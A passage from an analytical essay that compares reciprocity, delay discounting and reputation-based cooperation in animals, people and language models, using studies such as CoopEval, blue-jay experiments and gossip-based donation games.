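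The rates can also reflect something other than a response to the partner. Suppose a model cooperates for five rounds and then defects for five, regardless of what its opponent does. A tit-for-tat opponent would copy it one round later, and the model would seem to reciprocate. Opponents that never react avoid this problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's larger models cooperated in every round with a program that always cooperated, and far less with one that always defected. Unlike the DeepSeek model, they did not exploit the program that always cooperated, even though it could never punish them and the game had a known last round. However, Affonso ran only one game against each opponent with these larger models, so a single unusual game could change these results.

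Affonso classes Opus 4.6 as a strict reciprocator and Gemini 3 Pro as a grudge-holder whose play resembles permanent retaliation. They differ very little in forgiveness, as Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181. GPT-4.1 forgave even less often than Gemini 3 Pro but is classed as a strict reciprocator. A perfect tit-for-tat player would also be a grudge-holder under Affonso's 3 per cent cut-off, because it never cooperates straight after a defection.

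Gemini 3 Pro's lower rate of returning cooperation also has a simpler explanation than a grudge, which is that it never cooperated in the tenth and last round, even when its partner had just done so. Without that round, its rate would rise from 77.5 to roughly 87 per cent, assuming that its partners cooperated about as often in round nine as in earlier rounds.

Tit-for-tat and permanent retaliation differ in how they respond to a partner who defects and then cooperates again. Affonso does not report how often the models cooperated with such partners, but the round-by-round totals offer partial evidence. A player using permanent retaliation never goes back to cooperating, so the number of games in which it cooperates cannot rise from one round to the next. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 34 of 61 games in round three and 40 in round five, so it must have resumed cooperation in at least six games.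 Opus 4.6 went from 51 of 72 games in round two to 57 in round five, so it also resumed in at least six. Both models can therefore resume cooperation after stopping, but the totals do not show whether they did so because their partners had started cooperating again.

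## Valuing later rewards

A player that has found a reliable partner will still defect if it cares too little about later rounds. One possible cause is delay discounting, which means valuing a reward less the later it comes.

### How steeply animals and people discount

Psychologists often describe discounting with a hyperbolic function:

V = A/(1 + kD)

Here A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, and V is what the delayed reward is worth now. A higher k means steeper discounting. In 2004, Stevens and Hauser knew of estimates for only three species:

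| Species | k | 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 0.67 per second | 1.5 seconds |
| Rats | 0.17 per second | 6 seconds |
| Humans | 0.014 per month | 71 months |

Suppose a helper gives up something worth c, and the partner later returns a favour worth 2c. Helping is worthwhile only if 2c/(1 + kD) is more than c, so the delay D must be shorter than 1/k. On these figures, a pigeon should help only if the return comes within about 1.5 seconds and a rat only if it comes within 6, while a person could wait almost six years. Larger returns don't help the animals much. A rat would have to receive a tenfold return within 53 seconds, and a return that came a day later would have to be worth about 14,700 times what the rat gave up.

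The shape of the discount curve matters as well as its steepness. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same share of its value each second. Under hyperbolic discounting, it loses value quickly at first and then more slowly, so preferences can reverse as a reward gets closer. With k at 0.17, a rat offered one pellet now or two in ten seconds should take the one, because the delayed two are worth only 0.74 of a pellet now. If both options are 20 seconds further away, they are worth 0.23 and 0.33, and the rat should prefer to wait for two. Such an animal might favour cooperation while both rewards are still some time away, but defect once it could eat immediately.

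However, comparing these figures across species is unreliable. In the same units, the rats' k is about 30 million times the human one, and patience alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The animals were choosing food, while the people were choosing money, which can't be consumed on the spot and is just as useful a minute later. The people also did not wait through the delays. *LLM economicus?* (2024) describes the design behind the human figure, which comes from a 1991 study by Howard Rachlin and colleagues. Participants chose between some amount up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years. Rats and pigeons can't have such a choice explained to them, so they had to learn about each delay by waiting through it.

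The same animal can also be impatient in one setting and patient in another. Blue jays strongly prefer immediate food in the laboratory, yet in autumn wild jays hide acorns for later instead of eating every one they find.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, note that discount rates measured in the laboratory poorly predict behaviour elsewhere. They trace discounting to three broad sources: plain impatience; the risk of never collecting the reward, because the animal dies, the food spoils or someone else takes it; and a standard of value that changes over time, as when inflation makes next year's dollar worth less. An animal's risk of dying would justify discount rates only a tenth to a hundredth as high as those observed, so something else must explain most of the apparent impatience in these experiments.

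The experiments in which rats returned favours after up to six days tested memory, because the delay came between receiving help and returning it. They therefore don't refute the six-second limit. The experimenters had trained the partners who gave first, so the results don't show that rats will start an exchange for a reward days later. They do show that steep discounting need not prevent reciprocity in an animal that responds to help it has already received.

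### The blue jay experiment

Discounting should matter more when an animal has to learn from its rewards whether cooperation is worthwhile. David Stephens, Colleen McLinn and Jeffrey Stevens tested this in 2002 with pairs of blue jays. The birds played a repeated prisoner's dilemma by landing on one perch to cooperate or another to defect, and earned food pellets according to both birds' choices. One bird in each pair chose freely, while the experimenters made the other either always defect or play tit-for-tat.

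The experimenters also varied when the birds could eat. In one condition, the pellets dropped into a bird's food bin after every trial. In the other, they collected in a plastic tube over a series of trials, and the bird then got them all at once. The jays cooperated steadily only when the food accumulated and the partner played tit-for-tat.

The usual payoffs show why accumulation could make this difference. A bird that defects once against tit-for-tat gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round. If waiting halves the value of the later points, the loss feels like only 1.5, and defecting looks better. If all the food arrives together, the bird compares 2 with 3 at full value, and cooperating looks better.

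Stevens and Hauser take the experiment as evidence that discounting limits reciprocity. It is good evidence, because the species, game and partner strategy were the same in both conditions, but only one condition produced steady cooperation. Accumulated food did not make the jays cooperate with a partner that always defected, so patience helps only when the partner will reciprocate. But Stevens and Hauser saw no sign that the jays were playing tit-for-tat. A jay could have behaved this way by learning which perch filled the tube faster, without keeping track of its partner's moves.

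Stevens and Hauser also cite an experiment in which people who discounted the future more steeply cooperated less in a prisoner's dilemma. This kind of correlation is the main reason for measuring discounting in language models. But it is uncertain whether a model's answers about money predict anything about how it plays the game.

### Asking models about money and time

Researchers usually measure a model's patience by having it choose between sums of money paid at different times, as Rachlin's team did with people. *LLM economicus?* used their design and fitted the same hyperbolic function to the models' answers.

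These answers can depend on things unrelated to the money, such as the language of the question. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) found that OpenAI's GPT seemed more patient when the question was in a language whose grammar marks the future only weakly. Earlier researchers had reported that people who speak such languages are also more patient than other people. The model may have learned this pattern from what those speakers write.

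Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, ran a more careful test. They told a model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. For the one-year delay, the larger sum ran from $101 to $120 in $1 steps. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options half the time, and looked for the annual interest rate that best matched the model's choices. At the human k in the table above, a person would want $116.80 in a year in place of $100 now.

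They also calculated two scores to check whether this interest rate is meaningful. A reliability score measures how closely the model's choices fit a single rate. A competency score measures how often the model chooses correctly after being told which rate the user wants. The competency score serves the same purpose as the comprehension check that the capuchins failed. If a model can't apply a stated interest rate, its bad choices when no rate is stated don't reveal a preference.

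Newer models generally did better on both scores. In the one-year test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet was more consistent than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and accepted a lower interest rate. Giving the user any of 36 names made little difference to the results. This is reassuring about bias but only a mild test of stability, because a name changes neither the choice nor the reason for making it.

Small models' discounting can be much less orderly. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied the delay and the extra money offered for waiting, and estimated how much extra a model needed to be equally likely to wait or take the money sooner. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing before answering, it needed less extra money for longer delays. This is the reverse of discounting, as if someone wanted $10 to wait a month but only $5 to wait a year. The larger Qwen3-8B needed more for longer delays,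 as people do, but hardly discounted rewards that came after short delays. Both models are small, so these results don't show that disorderly discounting is common.

Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tried to change models' time preferences with a one-line instruction to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. They then gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each to name the first one where it would wait. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, both reasoning models, shifted substantially in the instructed direction. Some of the others, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, and the smallest Llama model's answers were scattered.

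The format may have exaggerated the gap. The prompt allowed only a number as an answer, so only models that reason before answering could work through the list. In the two models that did respond properly, patience does not look like a fixed trait, because one sentence changed it.

### Time preference inside a model

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) looked for time preference in the internal activity of a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from these numbers whether the model was leaning towards a short-term or a long-term option. The best, at layer 26, was right 99.2 per cent of the time.

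Such a classifier shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, the researchers copied internal activity from one prompt into another and checked whether the choice changed. This and three other methods pointed to layers 17 to 35. Adding a "long-term" direction to the model's activity at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. Adding the direction more strongly made the text worse. The study did not test whether the same intervention would make the model cooperate more in a repeated game. Such a test would link time preference to reciprocity much more directly than a questionnaire can.

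On a standard questionnaire about money, the models tested discounted later rewards between a third and an eighth as steeply as people. (The models' k values come from a different questionnaire and aren't comparable with the 0.014 per month above.) Another test casts doubt on whether the models are more patient than people. It offered Qwen3-4B $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and set a deadline for judging the result. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive before it, but the model still chose the ten-year option about half the time.

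The model's choice between the two rewards depended mostly on which appeared first in the prompt, and increasing the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. The model had a clear internal representation of time, but it barely affected the decision. Choosing a reward that can't be received by the deadline is not evidence of patience.

Among 29 other models given the same test, the leading ones did better. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose the deliverable option between 95 and 100 per cent of the time, though the smaller Claude models seem to have used a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines. Ruling out a reward that comes too late is part of valuing later rewards sensibly, and by 2026 the strongest models could do it.

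### Delay for a system that does not wait

A model that chooses $120 next year over $100 today does not wait a year or receive the money. Its answer is at most advice, a prediction of what a person would choose, or a statement of what it would do on someone's behalf.

Two of the three sources of discounting that Tannira and Bettencourt describe still make sense for such a system. A model handling a user's money should allow for the risk that the payer goes bankrupt, and for what the user could earn by investing the money in the meantime. The third source, impatience, does not apply to the model itself, which loses nothing by waiting, though it may take into account any impatience on the user's part.

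In a repeated game, an experimenter could stop after round six and wait a week before sending the prompt for round seven. Unless the prompt mentioned the week, the model would receive the same text as if no time had passed, whereas a jay would get hungry during the wait.

A model trying to maximise its total points has no reason to value them less because of the wait between rounds. It only has to allow for the risk that there is no next round, which the continuation probability measures. An animal has to allow for both the wait and the risk. If the wait reduces the value of points by a tenth, a continuation probability of 0.7 has the effect of 0.63, which is no longer enough to sustain cooperation with a tit-for-tat player under the usual payoffs.

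A language model has the kind of patience that matters to reciprocity if it gives later rounds the right weight. To do this, it has to use the information its scaffold supplies about how long the game may last. In real transactions, the scaffold may also need to include how much time has passed, since a supplier who promised a discount a year ago may no longer be in business.

### Changing the chance of another round

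Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros varied how long games were likely to last in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Most of their tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every player met every other in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. After each of five phases, the strategies that had scored best gained copies and the worst lost them. The prompt gave the past moves and the chance that the game would end after each round, which was 10, 25 or 75 per cent. These are the percentages of moves on which the models cooperated:

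| Chance of ending | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63.1 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| 25% | 47.3 | 76.8 | 80.2 | 87.1 |
| 75% | not tested | 2.2 | not tested | 95.7 |

When a game has a 10 or 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, later rounds are likely enough that cooperating with a reciprocating partner earns more points than defecting. With a 75 per cent chance, they no longer are. Against a partner who retaliates permanently, a player who always cooperates can then expect 4 points, while one who defects from the start can expect 5.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash adjusted correctly to the higher chance of ending, but GPT-4o mini did not. Gemini held 16 of the 24 places at the end of the tournament, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase.

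Selfish opponents alone can't explain Gemini's change of behaviour. When games are this short, about three-quarters of all moves are opening moves, which a player makes before seeing what its partner does. Even if all of Gemini's cooperative moves had been opening moves, it would have opened with cooperation only about 3 per cent of the time. The stated chance of the game ending is the only thing in the prompt that could have caused this.

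The models also wrote a short explanation before each move. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models classify a sample of about 3,200 of these. In the tournament with the 75 per cent chance, Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in 146 of the 148 explanations on which the two classifiers agreed. It cooperated after only one of those 146, in which it wrote that the match had "an expected duration of 4 rounds".

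That figure is wrong. The expected number of rounds is 1 divided by the chance of ending, or 1/(1 − δ) in the formula used earlier for total points. For a 75 per cent chance of ending, this is 1/0.75, or 1.33 rounds. Four rounds would be right for a 25 per cent chance of ending, so Gemini probably used the chance of ending as the chance of continuing.

Payne and Alloui-Cros point out the error and suggest that Gemini would probably have defected if it had calculated correctly. Its decision fits its mistake, since cooperation can be worthwhile in a game that lasts four rounds on average. They take this as a sign that the written reasoning shapes the move. One example is weak evidence for that, although it is consistent with the results of the sentence-by-sentence tests that Chaipat and colleagues ran on DeepSeek-R1.

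People can easily get this calculation wrong too. The description of the tournaments gives expected lengths of 9, 3 and 1.3 rounds, but the first two figures leave out the opening round and the third includes it. With the opening round included in all three, the expected lengths are 10, 4 and 1.33 rounds. The 30-round limit on each game reduces the first figure to about 9.6.

GPT-4o mini had a different problem. In one explanation, it mentioned the 75 per cent chance but drew no conclusion from it, and cooperated because this might build trust if the game went on. A one-sentence reminder about the long run helped Qwen3-8B in *SODE*, so a prompt that spelled out the consequence of that chance might have helped GPT-4o mini.

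These results come from small models, and the researchers ran each tournament only once. They also don't show that Gemini weighed later payoffs against immediate ones. It could have followed a rule of thumb such as "defect if the game is about to end". Changing the payoffs would test this. If mutual cooperation earned 4.5 points instead of 3, cooperating with a reciprocating partner would earn more on average than defecting, even with a 75 per cent chance of the game ending. A model that weighed the payoffs would then cooperate, while one using the rule of thumb would still defect.

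### Random and fixed endings

Games with random endings and games with endings fixed in advance can last the same number of rounds on average, but only a random ending can give self-interested players a reason to cooperate. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used this contrast to distinguish a response to the future from a response to the length of the game. They gave six models the instructions from economist Pedro Dal Bó's experiment with students, published in 2005.

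In the random games, a die decided after each round whether the pair would play again. The continuation probability was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives averages of one, two and four rounds. In the fixed games, the players knew that there would be exactly one, two or four rounds. Mutual cooperation paid 65 points each and mutual defection 35, while a player who defected on a cooperator got 100 and left the cooperator with 10. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative:

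| Players and type of ending | 1 round | 2 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, random | 9.2 | 27.4 | 37.6 |
| Students, fixed | 10.3 | 10.1 | 21.4 |
| Models, random | 33.3 | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| Models, fixed | 16.1 | 21.4 | 24.0 |

The students behaved much as the theory predicts. In games with only one round, it made no difference to their cooperation whether a die or a fixed rule ended the game. In the longer games, a random ending raised their cooperation by 16 or 17 points.

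The models also cooperated 14 to 17 points more when the ending was random. But the gap was just as large when the continuation probability was 0, which makes the random game the same as a single fixed round. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language about the future in the prompt makes models cooperate even when there are no later rounds.

This is mostly true of two models. Each model made 32 choices in each kind of one-round game. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in all 32 games with a random ending and 12 with a fixed one, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 20 and 8. The other four (GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) together cooperated 12 times out of 128 when the ending was random and 11 times when it was fixed. Both rates are about 9 per cent, almost the same as the students'. The average therefore combines two models that responded strongly to the wording with four that, in one-round games,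 treated identical incentives alike.

All six models did worse with the longer random games. With these payoffs, the continuation probability must reach 0.54 for permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation, and 0.64 for tit-for-tat. A probability of 0.5 is below both thresholds, and 0.75 is above both. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 increased the students' cooperation rate by 10 percentage points. No model's rate rose by as much as 1 point, and GPT-4o's fell from 48.4 to 36.6 per cent. The models Tewolde and colleagues tested in CoopEval were similarly insensitive to the continuation probability.

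Part of the explanation for the two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, may be that they cooperated in at most 9 per cent of choices, even when the game was likely to continue. Defecting wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the models were playing one another, and a game that is likely to continue makes cooperation worthwhile only if the partner returns it. Testing them against a scripted tit-for-tat partner would show whether they could take advantage of a longer game when cooperating was clearly in their interest.

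The models in this comparison date from 2024 and early 2025. Later ones can respond sharply to a known ending, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's ten-round games. Responding to a known ending is easier than adjusting to a probability that the game will end, because the model only has to detect that no round follows. Handling a random ending well requires estimating how much the later rounds are worth and comparing that with the gain from defecting now.

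## Using reputation: what partners did to others

Even the most patient player gets no return from helping someone it will never meet again unless a third person repays the favour. In indirect reciprocity, people who see or hear about the help can reward it later. Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues point out in *A model of local and global reciprocity* (2026) that we often judge friends by what we have seen them do, but usually rely on public reputation for strangers.

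Using reputation requires more of a player than direct reciprocity does. The player needs information about encounters it took no part in, a rule for judging them, and some way for the news to spread. A shopkeeper who has never dealt with a supplier has to hear that the supplier delivered late to another shop, and then decide whether the supplier was to blame.

Researchers usually study indirect reciprocity with the donation game. A donor chooses whether to give up *c* points so that a recipient gains a larger number, *b*, and both players then move on to new partners. Suppose each player alternates between the two roles, and donors help only people who have never refused anyone. A player who helps loses *c* points now and receives *b* in the next round, while a player who refuses keeps the *c* points but gets no more help. If a point in the next round is worth δ points now, helping is at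 least as good as refusing when δ*b* is at least *c*. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 3, δ must be at least 1/3.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that cooperation can be an equilibrium above this threshold in a game with no fixed end. This holds whether everyone sees each donor's choice or only hears about it from the recipient, provided that recipients tell the truth. If nobody outside the pair learns of the choice, self-interested players always refuse.

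### Judging someone who refuses to help

Suppose everyone starts with a good reputation, and Ben refuses to help Cara. The next day Ann meets Ben and refuses to help him. On the third day Dan has to decide whether to help Ann.

The simplest rule is image scoring, under which helping earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. Under this rule, Ben and Ann both get bad reputations, so Dan refuses to help Ann and gets one too. A more forgiving rule excuses refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. Under that rule, Ann keeps her good reputation and Dan helps her.

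| | Image scoring | Refusing a defector is excused |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's reputation after refusing Cara | Bad | Bad |
| Ann's reputation after refusing Ben | Bad | Good |
| Ann's points if she refuses Ben | 0 | 3 |
| Ann's points if she helps Ben | 2 | 2 |

Under image scoring, Ann does better by helping Ben, so if everyone reasons as she does, Ben loses nothing by cheating. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) explains that image scoring counts only what the donor did, so it treats punishing a cheat the same as exploiting a cooperator. Under the more forgiving rule, Ann does better by refusing. Some stricter rules also give her a bad reputation for helping Ben.

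In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort rules for judging donors by how much information they use. First-order rules, such as image scoring, use only the donor's action. Second-order rules add the recipient's reputation, and third-order rules add the donor's own. A third-order rule must cover eight cases, since the donor can be good or bad, the recipient can be good or bad, and the donor can help or refuse.

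Eight third-order rules, known as the leading eight, sustain cooperation especially well. They share five of their eight verdicts. Helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad, whatever the donor's reputation, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The other three verdicts can each be good or bad, which gives 2³, or eight, rules.

The richer rules work well only if people agree about one another. If Dan never heard that Ben had refused Cara, Ann's refusal to help Ben will look selfish to him. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites 2018 work by Christian Hilbe and colleagues in which the leading eight could become unstable when observers had different information. People may not use the richer rules anyway. According to Tewolde and colleagues, first-order rules seem to describe human behaviour better.

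### Reputation without language

To excuse Ann, Dan has to keep her refusal in mind while recalling what Ben did earlier. In *The psychological foundations of reputation-based cooperation* (2021), Héctor Manrique and colleagues argue that a large working memory can support this kind of cooperation even without language. They think it helps an individual wait for a reward, work out what others intend, and follow norms. They predict that most animals can manage only simple forms of reputation-based cooperation.

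Some animals respond to how they have seen an individual treat others. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger "client" fish but sometimes bite the client instead. In 2006 Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter reported that clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen behaving well than near one they had not seen at work. In a 2013 experiment by James Anderson and colleagues, capuchin monkeys took food less often from a person who had refused to help someone else.

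However, a client that picks a safe cleaner is avoiding a bite, and a capuchin that picks a kind person is choosing where to get food. Neither gives anything up to reward good behaviour, so these experiments show that animals can form opinions of third parties but not that they reciprocate indirectly.

Other results suggest that apes make little use of reputation. Jan Engelmann and colleagues found in 2012 that five-year-old children shared more and stole less when another child was watching, while chimpanzees behaved the same whether or not another chimpanzee was watching. In 2018 Christopher Krupenye and Brian Hare reported that bonobos preferred people who had hindered someone over people who had helped. The bonobos evidently could tell them apart, but indirect reciprocity requires a preference for those who help.

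Without language, only those who saw a refusal can learn of it. A language model can read about encounters it had no part in, and its scaffold can put a complete record of them in the prompt.

### Records of strangers in CoopEval

CoopEval is the most direct comparison of fixed and changing partners. Tewolde and colleagues tested six configurations of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with low reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B, a small instruction-tuned model. All except Gemini without reasoning worked through the problem in writing before choosing. The researchers prompted each one to maximise its own points.

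The models played the same four games as in *The Memory Curse*: the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and the trust game. With a fixed partner, each prompt showed the players' last three rounds together. With changing partners, the software paired players at random every round, and the prompt showed what each player had done in its last three rounds, with whom, and what that partner had done in return.

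A version with deeper records also showed how those other players had acted in earlier rounds, so a model could check whether a past defection was a punishment. The prompts put the chance of another round at 80 per cent. The scaffold matched each numbered agent to its record, so the models did not have to recognise anyone.

The table puts the average payoffs on a common scale, where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

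| Game | Single round | Fixed partner | Changing partners, with records | Changing partners, with deeper records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.32** | **0.23** |

With these payoffs, the average score in the prisoner's dilemma equals the cooperation rate, so the models cooperated about 77 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 41 per cent when partners changed. Records clearly helped in that game and in the trust game, but not at all in the traveller's dilemma.

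Some of the defection in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game happened before any player had a record. All the models except the two versions of Gemini undercut or free-rode in 50 to 100 per cent of their first moves. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also defected often in the first round when they played these games with a fixed partner, so a lack of information about strangers does not fully explain their defection.

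A good record could also be worth little in the public goods game. A player who never contributes earns at least 1 point a round. With deeper records, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning averaged 0.95 points, so it would have earned more by never contributing. Its partners did not reward its contributions enough to make up for the points it gave up.

The fall from 0.32 to 0.23 suggests that extra information made the models less cooperative, but almost two-thirds of it comes from the trust game. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the number of rounds shown and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, and deeper records produced the higher payoff in two of the five settings. The fall is surprising because the deeper records contain what a player needs to excuse a justified defection. The layout may also have contributed, since the prompt nested each opponent's history inside the history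 of the player who had met it. A short summary of the same facts might have worked better.

Tewolde and colleagues contrast the models' results with an earlier experiment in which people gave more under indirect than direct reciprocity. However, that experiment tested generalised reciprocity, so it does not show that people would have used these records better than the models did.

### Less trust in known cooperators

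In CoopEval, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record, although one might expect players to prefer a partner with a good record.

This does not necessarily mean that the models held good behaviour against anyone. All the players started together, so partners lacked a record only in the first round. By the second round, a model might already have lost points to a defector, and its own record might include a defection. A partner who had cooperated in the latest round could also have defected in one of the two rounds before it. Testing whether the record itself made the difference would require adding newcomers halfway through the game and comparing how models treat them and established cooperators in the same round.

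A model may also reason that a partner's record is irrelevant. The partner chooses at the same time, and the two probably won't meet again soon, so rewarding the partner for past kindness doesn't directly benefit the model. The model's only selfish reason to cooperate is to improve its own record, so it should be just as willing to cooperate with a stranger, unless it expects later partners to care whom it helped.

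### More cooperation when the future is less likely

Models playing the prisoner's dilemma with changing partners also earned more when another round was less likely. When the prompt showed three past rounds without the deeper records, their average payoff was 1.54 points with a 70 per cent chance of another round, 1.41 with 80 per cent and 1.32 with 90 per cent. With deeper records, the pattern was less regular, at 1.47, 1.36 and 1.41 points.

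Self-interested players should do the reverse. In this game, a player loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 when a partner cooperates. A cooperative move stays on the player's record for three rounds. With an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each round, the player can expect to play 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51, or about 1.95, of those rounds. If we ignore knock-on effects, the move breaks even if it makes each of the next three partners about 26 percentage points more likely to cooperate. That figure rises to 33 points when the chance of another round is 70 per cent, and falls to 21 when it is 90 per cent. A good record is therefore more valuable when the game is likely to last longer.

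The way Tewolde and colleagues scored the games may explain much of the result. They weighted each round by the stated chance of reaching it, so later rounds counted for less. The first round made up about 30 per cent of the score when the chance of each further round was 70 per cent, but little more than 10 per cent when it was 90 per cent. If models cooperated most in the first round, before anyone had a record, their average score would rise as further rounds became less likely, even if they made the same moves.

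This would also explain why the continuation probability made little difference with a fixed partner, where cooperation held up better over time. Comparing the unweighted cooperation rates in each round would show whether this explanation is right. Until someone does that, the result is poor evidence that models cooperate more because they expect the game to end.

When partners changed, payoffs were also higher when the models were shown two past rounds instead of three or four. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the models handle long histories badly, as many models did in *The Memory Curse*.

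### What simulated selection adds

Users may switch from models that earn them little to ones that earn more. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six configurations and let the higher-scoring ones gain share over 1,000 steps. With a fixed partner, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. Without any way to sustain cooperation, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

The score rose in this simulation because models that kept cooperating with one another earned more than models that provoked retaliation and so took over the population, without any model learning anything. The score also rose this way under two arrangements that do not rely on reciprocity. When players could hand their move to a mediator that cooperated only if enough others did the same, it rose from 0.70 to 1.00. When they could sign contracts that paid cooperators or fined defectors, it rose from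 0.80 to 1.00.

The researchers give no such figure for changing partners, because a model's score then depends on the whole population, not just its current opponent. Without selection, the two versions of Gemini earned the most with a fixed partner but the least with changing partners, at 0.28 with reasoning and 0.20 without. Qwen3-30B earned the most with changing partners, at 0.40. If users switched to the models with the best scores, they might drop the ones most willing to contribute in the first round.

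Strategies could also spread through training. Horibe and Toyokawa (2025) point out in *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model* that models change how people behave, and that developers then train new models on data from those people. A habit of ignoring reputations might pass from models to people and then to new models. A simulation based only on scores would miss this.

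### Gossip in place of records

Zhu and colleagues' agents learned what strangers had done from other agents' messages, not from an official record. After each donation game, the recipient posted a message about the donor that every agent could read. The recipient chose one of five tones, and the harsher tones signalled that the donor might not get help in future. Before each move, an agent read these messages along with its memory of its own games. No two agents met twice, so they could not reciprocate directly.

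Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o mini helped 36 per cent of the time. Never helping was the right choice for a self-interested agent, since nobody else could find out about a refusal, so GPT-4o mini's higher rate is not evidence that it was better at indirect reciprocity.

Across the eight models tested, gossip consistently increased cooperation. Agents identified persistent defectors and gradually stopped helping them. When some agents posted false messages, the others could check them against their own experience. Good-or-bad labels alone did not fully replace the messages. Reasoning models tended to help only when a good reputation made it worthwhile, whereas chat models often helped even when it wasn't.

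People can also use gossip this way. *The Reciprocity Gradient* describes experiments from 2007 in which people let others' reports guide whom they helped, even when the reports were unreliable.

Three features of gossip may explain why it worked so well when CoopEval's accurate records had a modest effect. A message such as "she refused me for no reason" already contains a verdict, so readers do not have to work one out from a list of moves. Everyone reads the same message, so they are less likely to disagree about a person's reputation. Donors also know that the recipient is about to comment on them, so they have reason to expect consequences.

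The two studies can't show which of these mattered, because they used different games and models. Zhu and colleagues' agents also wrote reflections on how to do better, and their prompt could include an explanation of the game's equilibria. Replacing the messages with a bare list of moves, and changing nothing else, would show how much the gossip contributed.

The theory behind the gossip system also assumes that recipients report honestly. If everyone lies or ignores the messages, everyone refusing to donate is also an equilibrium. An agent may have little to gain from telling the truth about a donor it will never meet again.

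### Models as judges

Verdicts support cooperation only if they follow a good rule. Wei and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in a three-player public goods game, where each contribution is 1 point and the pool is multiplied by *R*.

The researchers first searched all 262,144 combinations of a judging rule and a strategy for those that could keep cooperation stable against any rival strategy. They found 656 when *R* was 2, and 128 were left when *R* was only 1.1, so that cooperation brought little gain. These 128 all follow a principle that Wei and colleagues call "all good, help; one bad, halt". A player should contribute if both others have good reputations, but a good player should withhold if exactly one of them has a bad reputation.

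The case with one bad player matters most because a defector who enters a cooperative population is nearly always grouped with cooperators. If they keep contributing, the defector profits and its strategy spreads. Groups with two defectors are so rare at that stage that how they are judged hardly affects whether cooperation survives.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 12 cases, which covered both possible reputations for the player, all three combinations of reputations for the other two players, and both actions. Wei and colleagues ran each case 50 times, labelling the two actions neutrally as X and Y. When given a basic description of the game, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding regardless of anyone's reputation, which is close to image scoring.

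Two other prompts gave more guidance. One described what the leading eight have in common, and the other said the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free-riding, and that withholding could be acceptable. Both prompts made the models more likely to approve of withholding, especially when both other players had bad reputations. But when only one did, the models approved in a minority of runs.

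Wei and colleagues conclude that the models are too forgiving to protect cooperation, but the models' judgement is easier to defend morally. When *R* is 2, a contribution gives each player 2/3 of a point. A player who withholds it to punish one defector also deprives an innocent player of 2/3 of a point, and keeps an extra 1/3 for itself. Many people would hesitate to call that "acceptable", the word used in the prompt. The default answers may therefore reflect concern for the innocent player more than an inability to understand reputations. The prompt that stated the aim tests understanding better, and even there the models rarely found the rule that works.

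### Judging, acting and trusting

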